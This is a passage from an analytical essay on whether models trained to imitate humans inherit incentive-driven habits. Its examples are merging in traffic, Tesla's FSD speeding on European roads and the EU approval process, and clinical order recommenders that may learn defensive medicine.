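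| Average gap | Gap the car needs | Share it can use | Gaps until one is large enough | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 3 s | 13.5% | 7.4 | 6.6 s |
| 1.5 s | 2 s | 26.4% | 3.8 | 2.2 s |
| 3 s | 3 s | 36.8% | 2.7 | 2.2 s |
| 3 s | 2 s | 51.3% | 1.9 | 0.8 s |

In dense traffic, the more cautious car waits three times as long, an extra 4.4 seconds on average. In traffic half as dense, the extra wait is only about 1.3 seconds, so a test on quiet roads would hardly reveal which rule a car had learned.

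The table leaves out how other drivers react. Zhan and colleagues recorded cars that entered an extremely busy American roundabout without right of way and forced cars already inside it to stop. They note that drivers with right of way were mostly aware that others might do this and were ready to react. They also describe drivers at the front of a queue coming under pressure from drivers waiting, and even honking, behind them. Where most people push in, others learn to leave room, which makes pushing in safer.

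This can keep a habit going after its original cause has disappeared. Suppose drivers consider the danger of taking a two-second gap as bad as waiting 10 seconds if nobody else takes such gaps, and as bad as waiting 2 seconds if everybody does. If a share x of drivers take them, the danger is as bad as waiting 10 − 8x seconds. The gain is the 4.4 seconds from the table, so taking the gap is worthwhile once x exceeds 0.7. In a town where everyone waits for a three-second gap, no driver has a reason to change.

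Suppose a new pay scheme makes each quick merge worth another 6 seconds to every driver. The gain rises to 10.4, which exceeds the danger of 10, so all the drivers switch to smaller gaps. As they get used to one another, the danger falls to 2. If the scheme then ends, the gain drops back to 4.4, but this is still more than 2, so they all keep merging quickly. The practice has become a convention, which each driver follows because the others do. If only 40% of drivers had been on the scheme, the rest would have faced a danger of 6.8 against a gain of 4.4 and kept waiting for larger gaps. The old practice would then have returned when the scheme ended.

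This invented example shows why it is hard to say whether merging is incentive-shaped. Once the convention has formed, abolishing the pay scheme doesn't change how drivers merge, so the behaviour is no longer incentive-shaped with respect to pay. A fine that drivers disliked as much as 3 seconds of waiting would still change it, because taking a small gap would then be as bad for them as waiting 5 seconds. The answer therefore depends on which incentive would change, and whether it would change for one driver or for everybody. In Santiago, as Johnson and colleagues point out, a single bus owner who switched to paying drivers a fixed wage would have lost revenue, because per-passenger drivers on the same route could have taken that bus's passengers.

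A cloned driving policy can cause problems when a developer moves it to a place where drivers expect different gaps. If the car merges into two-second gaps where drivers expect three, it will make them brake. If it waits for three-second gaps where everyone else takes two, it will hold up the queue behind it, and other drivers may treat its hesitation as an invitation to go first. Knowing that a merging style began with a pay scheme is therefore not enough to judge whether it is bad for the place where the car now drives.

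The two groups of bus drivers in Santiago shared the city with the same motorists and had the same general customs, so local convention is unlikely to explain the difference in accidents between them. In a comparison between Germany and China, however, both the incentives and the conventions differ.

### Answers to the four questions

The way Santiago's bus drivers were paid very probably changed how they drove. The layoffs of Oregon troopers give similar evidence that policing affects driving in general. Neither study measured the gaps drivers accepted when merging, so the claim about merging is an inference from overtaking and accidents.

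Small-gap merging must be in the training data of any model that learned from dense city traffic. How much of it came from incentives is unknown, because driving datasets do not normally record how a driver earned a living. Uber could in principle find out for its own fleet. A developer that knew how drivers were paid could compare those who earn by the trip with those on a wage, on the same roads at the same hour.

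The experiment in CARLA makes it credible, but does not show, that a model merges aggressively because of its data. Poor skill is a serious alternative explanation. On a set of short test routes, the model that Zimmerlin and colleagues trained succeeded in 59% of merging scenarios, against 89% for the program it had learned from. The gap was smaller in scenarios with traffic signs, where they succeeded in 82% and 94%. A car that cuts in front of another may therefore have misjudged the space available. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training the same model once on hurried drivers and once on unhurried drivers, then comparing the gaps in traffic that each version accepts.

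No published transfer test in this group isolates a merging style that persisted abroad, but Wang and colleagues do show a local convention carrying over to another city. In one simulated scene, cars trained on Singapore's traffic kept to the left in Boston, and one drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on. Keeping left is required by law in Singapore, and a clone that does it in Boston is easy to spot. A clone that learned to merge with a two-second gap would be much harder to notice in a town where drivers leave three seconds, since it would mostly just make other people brake.

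## Speeding: a driving system from the United States on European roads

Many drivers go a little over the speed limit when they don't expect a fine, and a model trained on their driving may do the same. Tesla's FSD, which comes from the United States, can now be checked for this habit on European roads. Owners in a growing number of European countries have used it since April 2026 as FSD (Supervised), which Tesla renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in the autumn. In July a Belgian road-safety group tested it around Brussels, and it broke the limit on more than half of the 30 km/h stretches.

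The car may speed partly because it imitates American drivers, but a product setting, a misread sign or an unfamiliar local rule could also be the cause.

### From a Dutch approval to a European vote

Tesla's FSD does not meet all the requirements of UN Regulation No. 171, which covers systems that steer and brake while a driver supervises. Under Article 39 of the EU's Regulation 2018/858, a manufacturer can ask one national authority for an exemption if it shows that its new technology is equally safe. Tesla asked RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which granted a provisional approval on 10 April 2026.

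The approval was valid only in the Netherlands, but other member states may recognise it for their own roads. By 2 December twelve had done so, most recently Italy, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026). In Belgium, some local testing came first. The Flemish mobility minister said in May that Tesla would drive 5,000 km there to map the differences between Flemish and Dutch roads (Alvarez, 2026, *Belgium's Tesla FSD tests surpass 2,000 km, testing fleet adds more units*). *Belgium approves Tesla self-driving technology for public roads* (Belga News Agency, 2026) reported Belgium's approval on 11 June.

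EU member states vote on EU-wide approval in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27 must agree, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If they reject the system, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, along with the national approvals based on it. If they accept it, Tesla can deploy it in every member state. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, explains in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that Article 40 would then also require the Commission to propose changes to Regulation 171. The vote on Tesla's system could therefore change the rules for all such systems, and ETSC objects that the committee meets behind closed doors.

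*Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes more than 1,000 test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing and data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe. RDW also reports that nearly 40,000 cars had since covered about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". However, a car can break the speed limit without causing an incident.

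A Reuters investigation, published in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), found that other regulators were relying heavily on the work of the Dutch regulator, RDW, and that Tesla had pressed RDW to make its review less intensive. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that Tesla's own studies could not support its claims about crashes. RDW responded that it assesses all manufacturers independently.

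A vote seemed possible on 6 October but did not take place. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the meeting to consider the system was later postponed to 15 December. On 4 December the French transport minister announced that France would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France's support matters because most of the countries that had already approved the system are small, and the population threshold is hard to reach without the large ones. Germany had not recognised the Dutch approval by early December.

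### Three ways for the car to exceed the limit

The objections concern functions that let the car drive faster than the posted limit. *Speed Offset* lets the driver choose a margin above the limit, which in Europe could at first be as much as 50%. *Contextual Max Speed* raises the car's maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, without the driver having to choose a margin.

In American cars, Tesla's version 14, released in October 2025, replaced the speed setting drivers chose themselves with five profiles named Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. A writer at Electrek complained that he used to set the car to 10 km/h over the limit and it would drive at that speed, but now he could only choose a preset. EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*, a post by a seller of Tesla accessories, explains that the software calculates a speed from the profile,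 the posted limit and the flow of traffic. Tesla does not offer these profiles in Europe.

When a driver sets an offset of 20%, the resulting speed reflects a decision by that driver and by the engineers who provided the setting. With a profile or a contextual maximum, the software determines more of the speed, so habits the model copied from people can have more influence.

In a letter of 30 April, which Reuters obtained and Claims Journal (2026) printed, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against FSD unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. It wrote that letting automated systems do so systematically "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits". Finland and Norway also raised concerns. An Estonian official shared the worry about speeding, but Estonia approved the system because the driver remains responsible. Denmark's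 road authority took much the same view of responsibility.

Tesla made some concessions in the autumn. It cut the largest offset from 50% to 10%, and according to Jakobi the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts. Drivers must also hold the wheel when driving above 130 km/h. Even so, the Commission indicated in a letter before the December meeting that everyone involved still considered further technical changes necessary.

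### The legal argument and Tesla's answer

ETSC wants the member states to reject both European functions. It states its legal case in the title of its press release, *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). Tesla's own application supports part of this case. In *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for regulators, Tesla lists five exemptions it wants from Regulation 171. The fifth would let the car adjust its maximum speed to the traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit", so Tesla accepts that the contextual function needs an exemption.

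The list does not include the offset a driver sets. Presumably Tesla thinks the regulation already allows it, but ETSC disagrees. If ETSC is right, an exemption for contextual speed would not make the offset lawful, and Tesla would have to drop it or seek separate permission.

The dispute is older than Tesla's application. UN minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs show that ETSC had already argued for assistance systems that technically enforce the limits they detect. At the same meeting the Commission's research centre reported that crashes are more frequent on roads where vehicles travel at very different speeds, and concluded that managing everyone's speed works better than managing the speed of selected vehicles. That helps Tesla's side a little, since a car that keeps to 50 while others do 60 adds to the variation. (The general question of whether an automated car should match local traffic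 comes later.)

Tesla says that the human driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time, according to InsideEVs. It also says that the car does not go faster than the traffic around it. To support this second claim, Tesla took 708 samples from its test cars in Europe, all from moments when the contextual function had raised the maximum and the car was above the limit its software had determined. It dropped the low-speed cases, which left 680. In 668 of these, or 98%, the car was at or below the median speed of nearby vehicles going the same way. In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle.

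The study is less reassuring than it sounds. Since every sample shows a car above the detected limit, the study cannot measure how often that happens. Every sample also includes another vehicle ahead or behind. A car in a queue can hardly go faster than the queue, so most systems would pass this test whether they had learned their speed from people or just followed the car in front. The selection leaves out empty streets, where only the software and the driver limit the car's speed. On the other hand, some of the cars may not have been speeding. Tesla says that the function corrects for limits the software has determined wrongly, and a car doing 50 in a 50 zone is above the detected limit if the software has detected a limit of 30.

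### The Belgian test

The group Johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD over three days in July and drove about 400 km. It chose 30 km/h zones in the Brussels region, residential streets with a 20 km/h limit (*woonerven*), and cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists. Its findings appear in *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), published on 24 September:

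- In 30 km/h zones, the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the stretches tested. On those stretches its average speed was 44 km/h, and higher still where traffic flowed freely.
- In the great majority of these zones, the screen showed the driver a wrong limit. Often the car recognised the 30 sign and then displayed 50.
- In the residential streets, it exceeded 20 km/h in 42% of cases.
- In cycle streets, it did not apply the special rules and repeatedly tried to pass cyclists.

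The group cites a World Health Organization figure that a pedestrian struck at 44 km/h is almost six times as likely to die as one struck at 30 km/h. The group also found that the car was generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them. RDW told Reuters that it would consider the findings but that conclusions require a thorough evaluation of all the relevant information (reported in Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds*, 2026).

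Johanna.be, an advocacy group, chose places where it expected problems to matter, so the 55% does not describe Belgian driving in general. Its summary gives shares without the number of stretches, which determines how precise they are. With 50 stretches, a 95% confidence interval around 55% would run from about 41% to 69%, and with 200 from about 48% to 62%. The car sped often in either case, but the summary has no measurements of ordinary cars on the same streets, so we cannot tell whether it sped more than the people of Brussels do.

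### Does the car drive like an American?

Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, joked that the system was becoming more human by speeding, overtaking bicycles and misreading signs. FSD may have learned to speed from American motorists. Tesla tells European regulators that its neural network learns behaviours that "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". If Tesla's idea of high-quality driving includes keeping up with traffic that is over the limit, the network will have learned to do that.

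To see how this explanation competes with the others, it helps to separate the speed the network has learned for a kind of road from the maximum that the rest of the software allows. As a simplification,

car's speed = the lower of (learned speed, ceiling)

ceiling = limit used by the software × (1 + offset)

The table shows the ceiling on a street where the true limit is 30 km/h. It excludes the contextual function, which can raise the ceiling further.

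| Limit used by the software | Offset | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0% | 30 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 10% | 33 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 50% | 45 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 0% | 50 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 10% | 55 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 50% | 75 km/h |

An average of 44 km/h is possible in four of the six rows. Software that had read every sign correctly could drive at almost exactly that speed if the driver had set the old maximum offset. But if the averages in free-flowing traffic were above 45 km/h, the offset alone cannot explain them.

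The explanation with the best direct evidence is that the car was using the wrong speed limit, since the testers repeatedly saw 50 on its screen in 30 zones. The camera does not seem to have been at fault where the car first recognised the 30 sign. A zone sign applies to every street until the zone ends, but the software may have treated it as a sign for a single street and dropped the limit at the next corner. Map data that still gave the old limit would have the same effect. Either error can make a car speed even if all the drivers it learned from obeyed the signs.

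But a wrong limit only raises the car's maximum speed to 50, which does not explain why it averaged 44 rather than 35. Bends, junctions and other traffic partly explain the average, and the rest may well come from how fast people drive on similar-looking streets. The explanations can therefore be true together, since the car may have driven at a speed it learned from people on a street where the software should have prevented it.

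Missing local rules are a different problem, and the cycle streets are the clearest example. In most places a driver may pass a cyclist when there is room, and a model trained there would do the same in a cycle street, much as the cars trained on Singapore's traffic kept left in Boston. This is imitation, and it fits the definition of incentive-shaped behaviour, because drivers would pass fewer cyclists if the law forbade it. But it is not evidence about drivers who speed because the police are absent. CleanTechnica (2026) describes a similar case on narrow roads in the Netherlands, where two cars that meet should each move onto the strip at the edge. The Tesla tended to stay towards the middle, which almost forced the other car off the road.

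Errors about rules can also make the car drive too slowly. In an Australian test described by the University of Queensland (2026), the driver had to intervene more than 90% of the time at limits that apply only at certain hours, such as those near schools. Once, FSD obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, when it no longer applied. A human habit of speeding would not produce that mistake, but a system that reads the sign without applying the hours would regularly drive too slowly at some times and too fast at others.

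Even if the car copies human speeds, those humans need not be American. Tesla reports that trained operators drove 1,953,566 miles in Europe to collect training data, including 201,507 in Germany and 95,019 in the Netherlands. These operators worked for Tesla, probably with instructions to drive well, so their reasons for keeping to the limit differed from those of a late commuter. Tesla does not say how heavily it weights their recordings relative to those from North America. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Supervised Tackles Dutch Roads With Opposite-Lane Maneuvers*, another accessory seller's post, reports that since July Dutch cars have begun to receive the same generation of the network as cars in North America. If so, American and European recordings may have shaped a single model, which makes it harder still to attribute its speed to one country's drivers.

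### Evidence that would separate the causes

Tesla could settle much of this from its own logs. For each stretch of road in Brussels, it would need to provide the limit the software used, the offset, any increase from the contextual function and the speed the network would have chosen without a ceiling. American investigators have asked for similar records about FSD's traffic violations. RDW requires Tesla to report on the system every month instead of every year, and could ask for these figures too.

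The change in the offset can help outsiders work out which speed limit the software uses. Johanna.be could drive the same streets again with the offset at its new maximum. If the software uses the correct limit, the ceiling will have fallen from 45 to 33 km/h, and the speeding should nearly disappear. If it still uses 50, the ceiling will be 55 and the average could remain near 44. Tesla's concession would then have done little for the streets where the problem was most dangerous. ETSC's older proposal to enforce the *detected* limit would not have helped there either, since it would have held the car to 50. The comparison works only if the network has not changed in the meantime, and Tesla updates it often.

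To detect copying, the testers would have to look at streets where the speed ceiling does not determine how fast the car goes. Where the software wrongly uses a limit of 50, a car that copies people should still drive more slowly on a narrow street lined with parked cars than on a wide straight one. Researchers could then compare its speeds with those of ordinary drivers on the same streets and of Americans on similar streets. A close match with the Brussels drivers would count against the American explanation, while a match with the Americans would support it. As with merging, the cleanest test would be to train the same network twice, once on American recordings and once on European ones, and compare the two on the same Belgian roads.

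### Who pays the fine

The driver is responsible for speeding, at least under the rules that European regulators describe. The Danish road authority says that drivers have full responsibility for keeping to the limit when they use FSD, and a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry told Reuters that the driver "remains 100% responsible". Police in Parker, Colorado, took the same view after they stopped a driver for going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed the car, and the police replied that "driver assistance technology does not replace the driver", according to TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'*.

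This changes the incentive, because Tesla's software chooses the speed from moment to moment but the driver pays the fine. A driver who selected a 50% offset has little reason to complain. But one who drives at 44 in a 30 zone because the screen shows 50 may be fined for exceeding a limit that the car failed to display. Tesla's manual sensibly warns drivers not to rely solely on the system for speed limits, and this warning also keeps the responsibility with them.

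Speeding fines therefore put little direct pressure on the company that could change the behaviour, but regulators put more pressure on it. Tesla cut the offset to 10% after Sweden threatened to vote no and after French and German objections, much as it issued the recall over rolling stops after talks with American regulators.

### The four questions in the case of speeding

The Oregon layoffs make it very likely that enforcement affects how fast people drive. But they do not show that Americans drive faster than Belgians on quiet residential streets, or that a difference in policing would be the reason.

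If Tesla still trains on ordinary customers' driving, the training data must include some speeding. The amount is uncertain, because a company that selects its recordings may remove the worst speeding but keep the common habit of driving slightly over the limit with the rest of traffic.

The link between the data and the car's behaviour is weak. Johanna.be found that the screen showed the wrong limit in most of the 30 km/h zones, and Tesla sold a setting for exceeding the limit. These two facts are enough to explain why the car could reach 44 km/h. The American drivers' behaviour may help explain why the car did not drive more slowly, but no published test isolates its influence.

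FSD's speeding in Belgium does not show that it carried over American drivers' response to American policing. Belgian motorists may drive at the same speeds for similar reasons, and the person behind the wheel risks a fine in both countries. Better compliance in future would be just as hard to interpret, because a cap on speed could produce it whatever speed the network learned from people. With the correct limit, an offset of at most 10% and no increase from the contextual function, the cap in a 30 km/h zone is 33 km/h.

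## Defensive medicine: models trained on what doctors order

The typical American doctor spends nearly 11% of a career with an open malpractice claim, according to Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?*. Doctors may respond by practising defensive medicine, which means ordering tests, referrals or treatments, or avoiding risky patients, mainly to protect themselves in court. Software trained on past orders to predict which test or drug a doctor will want next could learn the defensive orders too. Researchers disagree about how many orders are defensive.

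### How far lawsuits change care

The best natural experiment comes from the US Military Health System, which insures service members and their families. Active-duty patients whom military doctors treat on a base cannot sue for malpractice. Dependents and retirees can sue over care in the same hospital, and anyone can sue after treatment at a civilian one. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared active-duty patients on and off base, then subtracted the same difference for patients who can sue in either place:

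effect of immunity = (active-duty on base − active-duty off base) − (others on base − others off base)

The subtraction removes any factor that makes base hospitals cheaper for all patients. In a second test, the researchers used base hospital closures, which sent many active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they gained the right to sue.

NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes a study of hospital stays among nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. With each of two methods, the researchers found about 5% less care where patients could not sue. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower, and they found no evidence that patients fared worse. They call the evidence on spending "suggestive".

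If the 22% held in ordinary American hospitals, liability would account for 22 of every 100 tests in their records. A model that copied those records would order 28% more tests than doctors who faced no threat of being sued (100 rather than 78). But the figure may not apply to ordinary hospitals, because military doctors are more likely to draw a salary, so they may gain less from extra tests, and active-duty patients are healthier than most people. The comparison could also understate the effect of liability. A doctor on a base may treat both a soldier, who cannot sue, and the soldier's spouse, who can, and the comparison does not count any cautious habit that the doctor applies to both.

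Emergency departments seem a likely place for defensive testing, since doctors there make quick decisions about strangers. Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, raised the standard for suing over emergency care from ordinary negligence to gross negligence. Patients now had to prove that the doctor consciously disregarded the need for reasonable care, knowing that serious injury was likely (Medical Xpress, 2014). *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) used bills for almost 4 million people on Medicare to check whether care changed after the reforms took effect, and whether it changed more than in neighbouring states that had kept their old laws, as Waxman explained in the interview *Malpractice Reform Did Not Change ER Doctor Habits or ER Costs*.

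*The Impact of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* examined three measures in each of three states: CT or MRI scans, charges per visit and hospital admissions. Its abstract reports no reduction in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was a 3.6% fall in charges in Georgia (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 6.2%). If the reforms had no effect anywhere and the comparisons were independent, at least one result this far from zero would still turn up about 7% of the time. The Georgia result may be real, but it is weak evidence on its own.

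Differences in legal rules and patients help reconcile the two studies. The military patients had no right to sue, and their doctors had worked under that rule for decades. Emergency doctors in Texas got a new protection that still allowed some lawsuits, and they may not have trusted it. Medicare patients are also mostly elderly, so many of those who arrive with chest pain or a head injury need a scan regardless of the law.

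Doctors' fear of lawsuits may have little to do with the law. *Fear of malpractice suits prompts more tests, emergency department referrals*, in I.M. Matters, describes a study by Carrier and colleagues (2013) that linked office-based doctors' answers to five questions about malpractice with Medicare claims for patients with new chest pain, headache or lower back pain. Worried doctors ordered more imaging for headache and back pain. For chest pain, they ordered fewer stress tests but sent more patients to the emergency department, so a model trained on their decisions might learn to do the same. Objective measures of risk in the doctor's state, such as the number and size of claims or a cap on damages, showed no consistent relationship with these differences in testing and referral.

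This makes it harder to attribute the tests to incentives. If worried doctors test just as much in states where lawsuits are rare, the tests would come from temperament or an exaggerated idea of the risk, and a reform might not change what they do. But doctors in every state could also be responding to a national climate of lawsuits, which comparing states would not reveal.

The belief that more care protects the doctor has some support. Jena and colleagues (2015) matched 18.4 million hospital admissions in Florida with the claims histories of 24,637 doctors. In six of seven specialties, doctors who spent more faced fewer claims. Among internists, the lowest-spending fifth (about $19,000 per admission) had a 1.5% chance of an alleged malpractice incident the following year, compared with 0.3% for the highest-spending fifth (about $39,000).

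The study's totals imply about 118 admissions per doctor per year. If an internist had that many and the extra spending caused the whole difference in risk, preventing one claim would take nearly $200 million of hospital spending. Because patients and insurers would pay for it while the doctor got the protection, a modest legal benefit can lead to a lot of care. But the study could not show whether the spending was defensive or why claims were fewer, and doctors who order more may also make fewer mistakes.

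### Why surveys give larger figures

Nearly three-quarters of doctors say they practise defensive medicine, according to Harvard Medical School. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (Waite, Brady and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which doctors ordered 38% of trauma patients' CT scans for defensive reasons. Only 2.2% of the patients who had these defensive scans were then treated differently. One estimate in Physician's Weekly puts the cost of care motivated by fear of lawsuits at $210 billion a year. Yet in 2009 the Congressional Budget Office expected aggressive liability reforms to cut costs by only 0.3%, according to RevCycleIntelligence.

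Part of the gap arises because a survey can count every order in which fear played some part, while a natural experiment counts only the orders that stop when the threat of a lawsuit is removed. In the earlier threshold example, a doctor could truthfully mention lawsuits in connection with every test, but removing the threat would stop only the tests for patients between 2% and 5%.

Motives other than fear of lawsuits can be enough to make doctors order extra care. In ACEP Now (2015), a researcher from the emergency study argues that doctors are reluctant to take risks on their patients' behalf and often believe that doing more reduces uncertainty. If removing the threat of a lawsuit changes nothing, he suggests, "perhaps defensive medicine is really just medicine". Doctors also have an interest in blaming lawsuits for waste, because doing so helps the case for malpractice reform.

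Natural experiments can instead underestimate defensive medicine, when a reform removes only part of the legal threat or when doctors' habits outlast the study. They still come closer to measuring how much of the demonstrators' behaviour would change under other rules, which is what matters for a cloned model. The evidence so far suggests that between almost none and about a fifth of testing would change, depending on the setting.

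### From past orders to suggested orders

Jonathan Chen and colleagues at Stanford built an early order recommender, OrderRex, on the principle that online shops use: doctors who ordered this also ordered that. The main worry about it, as Atlas of Science puts it, is whether common practice is ideal practice. Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *ClinicNet*, a later paper from the same group, trained a neural network on the records of 57,624 Stanford inpatients. It works in four steps:

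1. Whenever staff record something about a patient, such as a drug order, a test result or a diagnosis, the system takes the patient's record up to that moment.
2. It counts how often each of several thousand items appears in the past day, the past week, the past month and at any earlier time. In all, 19,661 numbers describe the patient.
3. The network turns these numbers into 1,639 probabilities, one for each order that a doctor might place in the next 24 hours.
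4. The software suggests the orders whose probability exceeds a cut-off, which was 50% in one of the main comparisons.

For a patient whose record mentions oedema (swelling from trapped fluid), a likely suggestion is furosemide, a drug that helps the body shed fluid.

During training, the network compares its probabilities with what the doctor ordered next. Wang and colleagues note that this treats doctors' decisions as the "gold standard", although they may not be the best decisions for the patient. For each possible order, training reduces the quantity

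−[w·y·log ŷ + (1 − y)·log(1 − ŷ)]

where ŷ is the network's probability and y is 1 if the doctor placed the order and 0 if not. The weight w makes the orders that doctors placed count for more, like the extra weight on clips of full stops in the driving example. With w = 1, the best ŷ is simply q, the share of similar patients for whom doctors placed the order. With any other weight, it is

ŷ = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

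Suppose that doctors order a scan for 10% of similar patients and that the weight w is 10. The best ŷ is then 53%, so the software suggests the scan for all of these patients. The extra suggestions come from the weight an engineer chose, not from doctors' fear of lawsuits.

Later systems learn from much larger or more varied records. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained models named Comet on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients. Comet generates a patient's possible future one event at a time, much as a language model generates words. In the years it simulated, lab tests and procedures appeared about as often as in the same patients' real records. A good forecast should include the defensive tests that patients will really get, but this becomes a fault if a hospital takes the forecast as advice about which tests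 a patient needs.

In *EHR-R1*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on records from a Boston hospital to recommend the next test, diagnosis or treatment. They scored it by agreement with the records, so a model that left out a purely defensive scan that a doctor had ordered would lose points. It averaged 0.67 out of 1, against 0.32 for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Some of this lead may come from better medical judgement and some from familiarity with how one hospital works, but the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

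In *CAREAgent*, Hou, Huai and colleagues (2026) started from 8,514 patient records in an existing dataset and 3,000 from the emergency department of a top-grade Chinese hospital. Their model first imitates worked examples that software generated from the records. It then learns by trial and error, with 60% of the reward depending on whether another language model judges its orders correct.

One can use the published scores to estimate whether such systems suggest more than doctors order. Precision is the share of suggestions that match an order the doctor placed, and recall is the share of the doctor's orders that the system suggested. Recall divided by precision therefore gives the number of suggestions per order.

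| System and test data | Precision | Recall | Suggestions per order placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's order sets | 0.15 | 0.46 | 3.1 |
| ClinicNet, same cases | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.5 |
| CAREAgent, existing dataset | 0.27 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| CAREAgent, Chinese emergency department | 0.23 | 0.40 | 1.7 |

The ratios are approximate because the researchers averaged their scores over patients. ClinicNet's ratio also depends on the cut-off, which the researchers set so that its recall would match that of order sets, the checklists that hospital committees write and doctors usually pick from. Still, all four ratios are well above 1. A system that suggests 50% more orders than the doctors it learned from placed cannot have copied the extra orders from them, so a high number of suggested tests is poor evidence of copied defensive medicine. Which tests a system suggests, and for which patients, would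 be better evidence.

### When the demonstrators change

Chen's group also asked whether it matters which doctors a recommender learns from. In 2018 they sorted 1,822 clinicians at a teaching hospital by whether their patients died more or less often than expected. They trained one recommender on patients of the 397 clinicians whose patients had unusually low mortality and another on patients of all clinicians, then compared the resulting order lists with clinical guidelines for six common diagnoses. They scored the lists by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

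The recommender trained on all clinicians scored between 0.86 and 0.91, and the one trained on only the low-mortality clinicians scored between 0.79 and 0.84. Sample size may account for much of this lead, because the first was trained on 5,230 patients and the second on 1,046.

*Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services* (2018) made a second comparison, between order patterns learned from teams that include trainees and those learned from services staffed only by senior doctors. Practice varied somewhat, but the top suggestions were similar.

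Neither comparison varied the liability rules, so neither can show how liability affects a model. Doctors with unusually high patient survival have the same reason to fear a lawsuit as their colleagues in the same hospital. Defensive tests are also unlikely to appear at the top of an order list, since nearly every doctor orders the same basic tests for pneumonia. They should be ordered mostly for low-risk patients, and a single list for each diagnosis doesn't separate those patients from the rest.

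Learning from doctors' corrections does not avoid the problem either. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes software that learns from clinicians' rejections of its advice and gives some clinicians' corrections more weight than others'. If the clinicians with the most weight share a bias, the weighting amplifies it. In the paper's example, which is the opposite of defensive medicine, an organisation has trained its doctors to refer few patients to heart specialists, so they reject the software's suggested referrals. The software then suggests fewer referrals and misses the few patients who need a specialist.

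No published study appears to have traced a model's extra tests to malpractice liability, but the military records would make such a study possible. Researchers could train four versions of the same recommender, one for each combination of patient (active-duty or other) and place of care (on base or off). They could then run all four on the same set of patients and apply the subtraction that Frakes and Gruber used. Any remaining difference in suggested tests would be good evidence that liability had shaped the models.

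### Patients whom nobody tested

Developers could instead train software on what helps patients. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, points out that the imitation objective leaves out the patient's benefit altogether, and describes a compromise that maximises

expected benefit to the patient − λ × distance from usual practice.

A larger λ makes the software follow custom more closely. Weisenthal keeps some weight on custom because departing from standard practice can cause problems. But to estimate the test's benefit, a developer needs to know what happened to patients with and without it, and hospital records of those outcomes are incomplete.

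A record shows what a test found only if a doctor ordered the test. It cannot show directly that an untested patient would have been fine. A patient who never came back may have been healthy, or may have gone to another hospital. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. It affects cautious and sparing doctors differently. Where doctors test almost everyone, a developer can see how rarely the tests in low-risk patients find disease. Where doctors test few people, the developer has no results for the rest. (Even a positive result doesn't show that finding the disease helped the patient.)

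Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that the missing results can make a model rank untested patients worse than chance. They trained three models that read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, to predict who would go on to have a stent or bypass. The training patients had all undergone catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Among patients who had had this examination, the models' AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.77. For untested patients, the researchers had to use a different outcome, serious cardiac events within 30 days, and the AUROC was between 0.38 and 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from chance.

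In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs have a heart disease that the ECG cannot show. Doctors notice worrying symptoms and test 40 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 healthy patients. The disease is present in 40 of the 135 tested patients (30%) and 10 of the 865 untested patients (1.2%). A model that sees only the ECGs and results of tested patients learns that a normal ECG means a 30% risk, when the true figure is 5%. If doctors test nearly everybody with an abnormal ECG, whatever their symptoms, the risk for that group is not inflated in the same way. The model can then predict a higher risk for a normal ECG than for an abnormal one.

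The study supports this explanation. Schubert and colleagues' models trained on types of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG still ranked untested patients fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUROC of only 0.31.

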